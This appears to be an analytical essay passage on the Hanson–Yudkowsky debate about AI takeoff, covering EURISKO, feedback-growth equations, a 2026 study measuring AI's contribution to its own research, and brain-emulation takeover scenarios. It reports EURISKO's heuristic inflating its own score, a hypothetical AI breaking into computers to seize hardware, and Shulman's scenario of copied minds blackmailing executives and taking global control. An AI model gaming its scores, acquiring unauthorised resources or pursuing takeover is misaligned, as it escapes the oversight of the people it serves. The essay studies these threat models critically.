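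Yudkowsky noticed an exception. Suppose that the compiler has a time limit and never finishes searching for improvements. A faster version will then find more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the improvements it finds are proportional to the searching it does, the next pass brings the gain to 24% and the one after to 24.8%. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2, and the gain can never exceed

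20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%.

On the same assumption, a first gain of 50% would eventually double the compiler's speed, and a first gain of 100% would make its speed grow without limit. Yudkowsky called the assumption unrealistic. A real compiler would probably run out of easy savings much sooner.

### What EURISKO did

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford, could change more than its speed. It grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring elementary mathematics. AM decided what to investigate using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lenat (1982) called "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. Lenat and Brown later wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines,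 but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that heuristics could examine, alter and create one another. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes one such change. One heuristic had succeeded many times, and another recommended generalizing anything with such a record. EURISKO therefore replaced "and" with "or" in the successful heuristic's test for when it might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was never actually relevant more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in such a test. It tracked how well these rules worked and kept two of them.

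At first, changes to heuristics almost always produced rubbish, because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code. Lenat divided the blocks into many small parts, each with a specific purpose. As their average length fell from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics.

Yudkowsky called EURISKO "a cycle more closed than anything that had ever existed". Lenat's paper shows that it was less closed than that. EURISKO could in principle modify the code that controlled it, but its attempts always caused bugs. It also rated its concepts and heuristics from 0 to 1,000 for worth, and one of its first new heuristics quickly reached 999. Lenat's group found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It survived because EURISKO favoured rules with high scores, and it could raise its own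 without having any goal of doing so. Heuristics could also tamper with any safeguard in the ordinary code, so the group moved a small part of the program into what Lenat called a "meta-level", which the rest could not change.

### The Traveller tournaments

Yudkowsky also wrote, half in jest, that EURISKO had become "world champion at Traveller", a science-fiction war game, without having played a human before. The contest was in fact a US national one, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Lenat entered fleets in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. Neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

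Lenat gave EURISKO the rules and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most of the other players used. The program simulated battles between variants and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* (Johnson 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange and sank five, but it had enough ships to outlast the enemy.

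Much of the advantage came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that most of the discoveries concerned the rules of the game and had little application to real navies.

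He also did much of the work himself. The program ran overnight, and each morning he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a later online discussion, admits to knowing nothing about the contest but suspects that even this split was generous to EURISKO, which Lenat was promoting, and that the program was just a tool for tedious simulations. Even on Lenat's figures, the feedback loop that won the tournaments relied on a human every day, as Engelbart's had.

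### Why EURISKO stalled

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because its improvements did not trigger enough new ones. Lenat had helped by pruning the heuristics, but eventually even he couldn't push the program any further. Its changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is his main example. To illustrate search without insight, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers. They eventually have so many special cases that general addition would bring them no advantage, so they never evolve it.

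By this definition, EURISKO had at least one insight. It concluded that the best choice in fleet design is nearly always near, but not at, an extreme, so it used 96 ships where the rules allowed 100. When the organizers changed the rules for 1982, many of the old designs became useless, but this heuristic quickly led to a new ship that filled a key role in the winning fleet. The day before Yudkowsky's diagnosis, Hanson had commented that insights differ enormously in scope, with many small ones and a few large ones. If so, EURISKO's insights were too narrow or too few, and "lack of insight" explains little until someone can say how broad an insight has to be.

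Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory of why EURISKO failed, which had led Lenat to move on to a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts. Lenat's 1983 paper, written while the work was still going on, reports a disappointment in mathematics but no general stall. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including eleven valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that people had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

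### Five levels of improvement

To explain why Engelbart's tools had not been enough, Yudkowsky divided the causes of human achievement into five levels:

1. The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection.
2. The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, such as those that let people see. People use them without knowing how they work.
3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the methods of science.
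4. Knowledge includes facts such as how gravity works or how much weight steel can bear.
5. The object level consists of particular problems, such as building a bridge.

A change near the top of the list affects everything below it. A mouse helps people with particular tasks but doesn't change their brains. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". An AI could connect the bottom of the list to the top. If someone asks it for a better way to store memories, that is an ordinary object-level problem, but an AI that stores its own memories by the old method can install the solution in itself.

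In comments on *Recursion, Magic*, the post that introduced the levels, Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. He wrote that many innovations let people change something they previously had to accept, and that each makes everything else easier to improve. Yudkowsky later replied that farming, which fed more inventors, differs from an AI rewriting its own code, and that people must distinguish the two before they can argue about whether their effects are similar. That justifies using separate terms, but his argument also depends on the cognitive level mattering far more than the others, and he had called the boundaries between levels "semi-arbitrary".

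### The reply to Hanson's example

"Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", on 26 November, applied the levels to Hanson's case. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart had greatly underestimated the work done by parts of the brain that people can't observe in themselves. A computer makes it easier to move text around, but it doesn't supply good sentences or arguments. If Engelbart's estimate of the share of writing effort spent fighting the typewriter was ten times too high, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper by Engelbart.

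Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky seriously believed that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than they were in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky said that the only gains that mattered were those people could reinvest in making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

He also argued that a small team gets nearly all of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the technology it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. The same applies to *k*. If each improvement in computing leads to 1.5 others across the world, spread in proportion to who does the work, a team that does 1% of the work has an internal *k* of 0.015 and would have to do two-thirds of the world's work to reach 1. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart would have fallen short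 even if he had made his own chips and generated his own electricity.

This part of the reply is close to Hanson's explanation, since both men say that a small team can't get far ahead while it depends on thousands of engineers elsewhere. They differ over whether an AI could replace those engineers. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if the UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. Hanson expected minds to need the same slow accumulation of details as other complicated things. In a post comparing minds with cities, he argued that both have so many interdependent parts that nobody ever knows enough to manage a vast redesign. This is another objection to locality, and it applies whether or not the AI has goals.

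### Testing the explanation

Yudkowsky already knew how both projects had ended when he explained them. His figures for Engelbart are illustrative, and nobody had measured *k* for the team or for EURISKO. Lenat counted EURISKO's new heuristics but did not report how many further heuristics each one produced, which is roughly what measuring *k* would require.

The two explanations also differ. Engelbart's engineers had human insight but couldn't rewrite their brains. EURISKO could rewrite its heuristics, and Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, but it lacked insight. Recursion alone therefore wasn't enough, but someone who can cite either recursion or insight can explain almost any failure by saying that one of them was missing. The two explanations together do imply that a system with plenty of both will take off. Testing that prediction would require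 a way to measure how much of each a system has before seeing whether it succeeds.

The claim about ordinary tools would be easier to test. Researchers could let one group of programmers use the tools it made in the previous round, restrict a similar group to the original tools, and compare how quickly each group builds the next set. If the first group's advantage kept growing each round, Yudkowsky would be wrong about tools that leave the brain unchanged. Hanson's claim that progress needs thousands of small insights also lacked a measurement. A small team that pulled far ahead of the world by improving its own tools would still count heavily against it.

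Lenat was more explicit about this weakness than either of them. He used a list of conditions for successful discovery to explain why AM and EURISKO had worked in some fields and failed in others, but he had drawn the list from those same results and called the argument "admittedly circular". Only new applications could test it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. In 2013, Yudkowsky's *New report* presented his paper on the returns to cognitive reinvestment as a set of open problems that he hoped economists would work on.

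## Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky wrote in "Recursive Self-Improvement", on 1 December 2008, that he expected AI to take off within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He set out the mathematics behind that speed in this post and two more that week, "Hard Takeoff" and "Sustained Strong Recursion". His fullest example in the debate is a society of chip designers who run as software on the chips they design.

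### Simple and compound interest

The mathematics starts with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, the total grows exponentially, like the distance covered by the accelerating wheelbarrow. Yudkowsky generalized this change. If a process has produced an amount *y* = *f*(*t*) by time *t*, feeding its output back into it replaces the equation with

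d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

For the bond, *y* = *mt* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ. Yudkowsky used equations like this to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue: "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving them.

Strong recursion requires feedback that repeats. "Sustained Strong Recursion" describes a man earning $100,000 a year who buys a single $10,000 bond paying $500 a year and thinks he has discovered recursion. His total earnings after *t* years rise from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still linear growth. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow as 100,000*e*^(0.04*t*) and double about every 17 years. Yudkowsky tested whether a loop was strong by imagining that $10,000 fell out of the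 sky. The windfall permanently raises the man's income if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but makes no lasting difference if he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens.

Tim Tyler had argued in the comments that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's next generation of chips would be delayed if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, but he had never worked at Intel and invited anyone who had to correct him. Hanson later wrote that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree. If Harris was right and designers did depend on the newest chips,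 a strong recursive loop already existed and had produced only exponential growth.

Hanson also asked what counted as recursion, since two things can speed each other up without growth accelerating. If recursion instead meant a particular change to an equation, he argued, a system either had it or lacked it, and Engelbart's team could not have been "insufficiently" recursive. Yudkowsky replied that recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, and that the question about Intel was whether much better computers would have a tremendous or a fractional effect on its progress. Hanson did not see where the line between the two lay.

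### Eighteen months, then nine

In the chip example, the researchers themselves run on computers, along with everybody who finances their factories and buys their chips. Yudkowsky first wrote Moore's Law as

*s* = *R*(*t*) = *e*ᵗ,

where *s* is the speed of computers and *R* describes what research achieves in time *t*. For human researchers, the historical record can't show whether *R* depends on calendar time or on how long the researchers have spent thinking, because the two pass together. Yudkowsky preferred thinking time, since research is what improves chips and the motion of the planets is not. For researchers who run on their own chips, thinking time *y* passes at the speed of those chips, so

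d*y*/d*t* = *s* = *R*(*y*) = *e*ʸ.

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches the constant *C*.

With a doubling time of eighteen months, the first doubling takes eighteen months on the calendar. The second also takes eighteen months of thinking, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so only nine months pass outside. The third takes four and a half. The series

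18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36

never exceeds three years, however many doublings it includes.

The sum assumes that the researchers get faster only at the end of each round. If their speed rises continuously, it follows the equation d*s*/d*t* = *cs*². One factor of *s* comes from each improvement being proportional to the current speed, and the other from faster researchers making improvements more quickly. If the speed starts at 1, *c* is ln 2 divided by 1.5 years, or about 0.46 per year, and the speed becomes infinite after 1/*c*, or about 2.2 years.

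Yudkowsky pointed out that no physical system can do infinite computation in finite time, and he also considered a temporary limit. Suppose that chips would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030 in the ordinary world, and that the simulated researchers hit the same barrier and need ten years of thinking to get past it. If they started at normal human speed in 2008, they are running 256 times faster by the time they reach it, so the delay lasts about two weeks on the calendar. The example also passes the windfall test, because giving the researchers chips from six doublings ahead speeds up progress, as seen from outside, by a factor of 64.

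He said the example was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it missed the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become faster without becoming smarter. It also assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the researchers. If instead three of the eighteen months are spent on a physical process that can't be sped up, the doublings take 18 months, 10.5, 6.75 and so on, but never less than three. A thousandfold increase then takes about five years rather than three, and growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of just over three months. The fixed delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is still far faster than any economy has achieved.

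### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky used the term "soft-takeoff keyhole" for the narrow range of returns that would allow a gentle takeoff. He cited the exponential growth of human knowledge as part of his evidence that an AI would miss this range, but wrote in a postscript that he had taken the idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil without examining it. He was no longer sure that humanity had learnt as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history, though he still thought that resources had grown exponentially and that output per worker probably had too.

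One family of equations is enough to test how narrow the keyhole is. Let

d*s*/d*t* = *cs*ᵖ,

where *p* measures how strongly present speed helps with further improvement. Yudkowsky's substitution produces the same family. A process whose output has grown as *t*² becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*², and one that has grown in a straight line becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*. The table starts every case at the same speed and with the same initial rate of growth, which would double the speed in eighteen months if it continued.

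| Power *p* | Long-run growth | First thousandfold increase | Second thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 2,200 years | 2.3 million years |
| 0.5 | square of time | 134 years | 4,300 years |
| 0.9 | tenth power of time | 22 years | 43 years |
| 1 | exponential | 15 years | 15 years |
| 1.1 | infinite after 22 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 | infinite after 4.3 years | 4.2 years | 48 days |
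| 2 | infinite after 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 19 hours |

If a gradual takeoff means that the second thousandfold increase takes between five and fifty years, *p* has to lie roughly between 0.9 and 1.1, which on these assumptions makes the keyhole as narrow as Yudkowsky claimed.

Speed still grows in the cases below it. When *p* is 0.5, for example, speed rises forever, though by a smaller percentage each year. For curves like these, the version with feedback is slower than the original only at the beginning, although Yudkowsky told Hanson that it would be slower with sublinear returns. If computer speed would have grown as the square root of time under human researchers, researchers running on those computers eventually make it grow in direct proportion to time, which is faster. Progress stops only if the improvements run out, as they do for a compiler that compiles itself.

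The dates also depend on *c*. If *c* were a hundred times larger, the two figures for *p* = 0.5 would be 1.3 years and 43 years. Such an AI would improve enormously in little more than a year and then slow down for decades, which is neither a flat line nor a foom. In his conclusion, Yudkowsky also treats *p* as if it could be almost any number, which would make a value close to 1 a coincidence. But such a value would not be a coincidence if something tended to keep growth close to exponential.

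### A sudden increase in hardware

In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect jumps that no smooth equation would predict. He imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds work that pays for renting far more computing power. Even if ten thousand times the hardware makes its search only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement to its code also runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so each one has a larger effect and is more likely to lead to others.

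The first effect raises *c* once, and only the second could raise *p*. Yudkowsky did not estimate the second effect's size. The tenfold figure was a guess about an AI somewhere between a chess program and a person. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, had observed that chess players seem to gain rank in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas programs need exponentially more computation for the same gains. Yudkowsky attributed this difference to Deep Blue searching through moves while Kasparov had learnt the regularities of the game.

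Yudkowsky thought computers already had much more speed than people knew how to use for thinking. A processor of the time ran at two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the right program might suddenly make thought much faster. He contrasted the slow growth of hominid brains with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

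An AI that breaks into other people's computers is acting on its own plans. But it would gain the same speed if its programmers rented the computers, so the argument about hardware doesn't depend on the AI having such plans.

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. The AI would need to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, as well as its own source code. Because feedback would magnify every jump and bottleneck, he did not believe that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically.

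### Many factors and exponential growth

Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, he wrote that dozens of factors normally develop together and feed back on one another through several loops, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. He added that a growth rate sustained over sixty doublings was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate.

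Models of endogenous growth already contained such loops. In Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the number of possible combinations of old ideas grows faster than exponentially, but people need time and money to turn them into something usable. This work limits how fast the economy can grow, so growth eventually becomes exponential.

A simpler model shows how exponential growth can be common without being a coincidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and

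d*A*/d*t* = *L* · *A*ᵖ.

Economists have found values of *p* well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower percentage progress. But if the number of researchers keeps growing, technology settles into steady exponential growth. For example, when *p* is ½ and the number of researchers doubles every twenty years, technology eventually doubles every ten.

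This supports Hanson's observation but limits what it shows about AI. The steady growth in the model comes from a supply of researchers that grows for outside reasons. If AIs do the research, and better technology makes them better researchers, then *L* rises with *A*. Suppose that it rises as *A* to the power *q*. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*ᵖ⁺*q*, with the exponent *p* + *q*,

and growth accelerates whenever *p* + *q* is more than 1. Yudkowsky was right that closing the loop can change the kind of growth. Hanson was right that it does so only if the new feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns. Neither had an estimate of *q* for AI.

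Yudkowsky expected high returns beyond the human level because human thinking has many visible flaws. He guessed that the thinking part of science would go at least a thousand times faster if scientists spent no time on false leads, silly ideas they refused to give up, or bathroom breaks. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Flaws show that a better mind is possible, but *q* depends on how hard it is to find one.

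### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated more computers, faster computers and better algorithms as investments that let a mind do more work later, and asked whether the returns could last. The philosopher David Chalmers had addressed a similar question with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems a mind can design.

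The paper compares three possible answers:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", an amount of work *w* brings a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting the return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any more. With natural logarithms and *w* = 1,000, the first three returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Engineers might build millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and get little more from them than from one.
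- In an "intelligence combustion", the return is just large enough to sustain growth, as it has been in the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the return is much larger and arrives quickly, because an AI can rewrite its software or obtain more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

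The paper extends the 2008 comparison with Fermi's uranium pile by noting that about 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium arrive late. Without them, the pile's multiplication factor was only 0.9946, so the reaction depended on the late neutrons and took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the factor to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, a loop that runs through software can be far faster than one that runs through factories, even if both can sustain themselves.

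Yudkowsky chose the word "microeconomics" because a rational agency looks for the easiest way to improve and tries to get around obstacles, whereas uranium in a reactor does not push a neutron-absorbing rod back out. The AI is therefore more of an agent here than in the 2008 equations. But he used "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and asked whether a single AI or a population of them could sustain the process, so we can't tell from the size of the returns alone whether a takeoff would be local. He wanted each side to write down its return curves and say which historical observations would refute them.

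### Measuring the loop

Much of the progress since then has come from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had advanced and generalized much faster and earlier during the 2010s than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than the part of his forecast he was sure of. He also separated two claims he had often made together. An AI well above von Neumann's level, with access to its own code, would certainly be able to keep improving itself. Before that, AIs might improve a great deal just through more hardware and longer training.

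The second claim describes a route that he had thought unlikely in 2008. On 3 December that year, he listed possible courses for AI development. In one, programmers with only partial insight push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability, while the AI itself contributes little. He said this would count somewhat against him. His analysis ruled out such an AI continuing smoothly past the level of a very smart human without ever understanding its own workings and without taking off. Deep learning therefore progressed faster than he had expected, but people made most of the improvements.

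Cunningham and colleagues have now tried to measure how much AI contributes to its own progress. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and a more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Growth accelerates if a 1% rise in *A* speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, and gradually fizzles out if the effect is less than 1%. Exponential growth is the "knife-edge" between the two. This elasticity is the exponent in the earlier equations, and 1 is the dividing line Hanson asked for.

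For the loop through AI research, the condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort;
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort;
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.

Efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so the paper sets the first number at 1. It sets the third at 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

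The paper's rough estimate is that productivity rises 9% for each point a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If the gain in early 2025 was close to zero, a fourfold increase over sixteen points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have increased more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

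They stress how uncertain this is, and a change in either figure could easily change the result. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary, and one that covers every part of building a model is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

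The AI companies' own figures show models doing more of the research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

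These figures don't measure how much each round of improvement helps the next. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and OpenAI's figure is for an input. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research is lower than the paper assumes and the threshold is higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that greater participation by AI does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. It adds that such a process can run through people, many AI agents, automated tests and the computers they all use, and doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. Even a strong loop could therefore belong to a whole laboratory rather than to the single mind Yudkowsky described.

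The loop may also weaken as it runs. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that step becomes, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because it looks like self-sustaining acceleration until the other step limits further gains. AI might also become much better at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the rest of research or at work in the wider economy.

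Forecasts differ widely. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective computing power (hardware combined with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts cover different events, since an AI could build a successor without starting an acceleration.

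Past algorithmic progress may itself have depended on growing amounts of hardware. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods had helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *C* is capability and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays fixed, better algorithms help only until *A* equals *T*, and capability then remains at *T*². Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more hardware, in which case AIs working with fixed hardware might find different ones. If the formula is closer to the truth, an AI that could rewrite itself perfectly would still have to wait for more computers, or obtain them as Yudkowsky's AI did.

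## Brain emulations and takeover by copied people

Yudkowsky used his simulated chip designers only to illustrate feedback, but Hanson expected people to run as software one day, as brain emulations. From 22 to 24 November 2008, shortly before Yudkowsky wrote about the designers, the debate turned to what would happen if somebody built an emulation. Five chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book come from this exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Since an emulation copies a particular person's brain, the actors in these posts have ordinary human minds, with mixed motives and inconsistent preferences. Hanson first called emulations "bots" and then, in the comments, "ems".

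### Hanson's scenario

"Emulations Go Foom" first considers when investors would fund a brain emulation project. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society. Hanson doubted that anyone would pay that much. Investors would keep only a small part of the benefit, and anyone with a trillion dollars would have heard too many crazy claims from clever-sounding people to be convinced. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, showing others what to avoid.

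Eventually one project would make an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, and he expected news of a success to attract enormous investment, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then try to make its em cheaper by simplifying the emulation while checking that the em stayed sane. Costs would fall easily by several orders of magnitude, then only slowly.

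In Hanson's scenario, some project would start selling ems once they cost well below the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Selling would risk leaks, but the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems, and the first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell one or to reach the lowest costs. The winners might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson did not see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Ems would work on making cheaper ems and better chips, and this feedback would soon make the whole economy grow much faster. Many firms and countries would share in this fast takeoff.

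### Millions of loyal copies

Shulman's first comment addressed Hanson's exception for a cartel. In Shulman's scenario, the leading project scans a few clever people who share an ideology and know how to improve ems. Copying them gives the project millions of workers who start with exactly the same aims, where it could once have hired only thousands of experts. Shulman wrote that copying was an easy way to build cartels with an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

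He also described a national version, in which a country that controls much of the world's computing hardware develops emulation in a secret programme and scans only people selected for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests copies of them, to destruction if necessary, and inspects their software directly. Some of the ems run military robots and watch the human population, while nuclear weapons deter foreign attack. Others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. The state regularly restores them from earlier recordings so that their values don't drift. After billions of person-years of research, which take little calendar time, the ems rapidly build up industry and extend their control to the rest of the planet.

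Copying gives the project its workforce, but its lead depends on secrecy and shared aims. If the method leaks, other countries create their own workforces, and the outcome is much closer to the one Hanson expected. If the copies quarrel, one of them will probably leak it. Secrets normally get harder to keep as more people know them. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that it stays secret that year is about 37%. With ten thousand people, the chance is less than one in twenty thousand. Copies of one carefully tested person would not behave independently, so a project might grow to a million workers without the usual increase in risk, although every copy would share any flaw the tests missed.

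Shulman's argument requires the copies to agree on which outcomes are better and to keep agreeing long enough to win. They don't need a utility function for this, since people in armies and companies manage it to some extent without consistent preferences. The argument also doesn't require an AI that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky considered calling ems nonrecursive, since they are "just people in silicon instead of carbon". But if ems find a way to run ems with less computing power, the same hardware supports more researchers. This is still a feedback loop, though it increases the amount of thinking rather than its quality.

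Yudkowsky also doubted that the scenario could stay this simple, arguing that anyone who could make ems a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the efficiency gain was relative to a first em that would probably copy far more detail than it needed. Shulman asked whether ems could spend a hundred years studying in eight hours, split into a million copies, and still fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson said his post assumed no other form of machine intelligence.

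### Hardware and secrecy

In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman gave a small model of the research. *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving ems, *h* is the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

He wrote that steady doubling would need a different function *e* for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would cause "an immediate explosion". A reader in the original thread on Overcoming Bias asked for someone to explain this with equations. Suppose that *e* = *as*ᵖ, so that

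d*s*/d*t* = *ahs*ᵖ.

This is the equation from the soft-takeoff keyhole with *ah* in place of *c*. Growth is exponential when *p* is 1. Ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast without changing *p*. If progress was going to slow down, it still does, but the project gets through ten years of it in one. Shulman's claim about needing a different function therefore holds only for a fixed doubling time.

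That could be enough for a takeover, because the project only has to outpace its rivals. Shulman expected a few thousand human researchers to still be making substantial progress when ems became cheaper than engineers. A government could then devote much of the country's server capacity to running millions of copies at once. In his model, a researcher-year counts the same whether it comes from adding a researcher or from giving existing ones more time. Yudkowsky argued in December that extra researchers achieve much less than extra time, but a project with ems can use hardware to run them faster as well as to run more of them.

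Shulman thought a government would seize the method from any private firm it knew had it. If the firm kept the method secret, its ems could write music, games and books for sale online, or staff phone sex lines, without their software leaving the building. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for computing power, and promise them "the Moon", blackmail them or win them over. This is the least convincing part of his case, because the firm would have to sell on a large scale, rent computers and threaten powerful people without anyone finding out what it had.

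Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" suggests that secrecy would be even harder. He imagined a group with $300 million renting off-peak computing power, which might let it use about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that it had made an em. The em might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The group would accept a loss for the prestige, and everyone else would see that falling computing costs would eventually make ems cheap. Governments would then spend trillions on ems years before ems dominated the economy.

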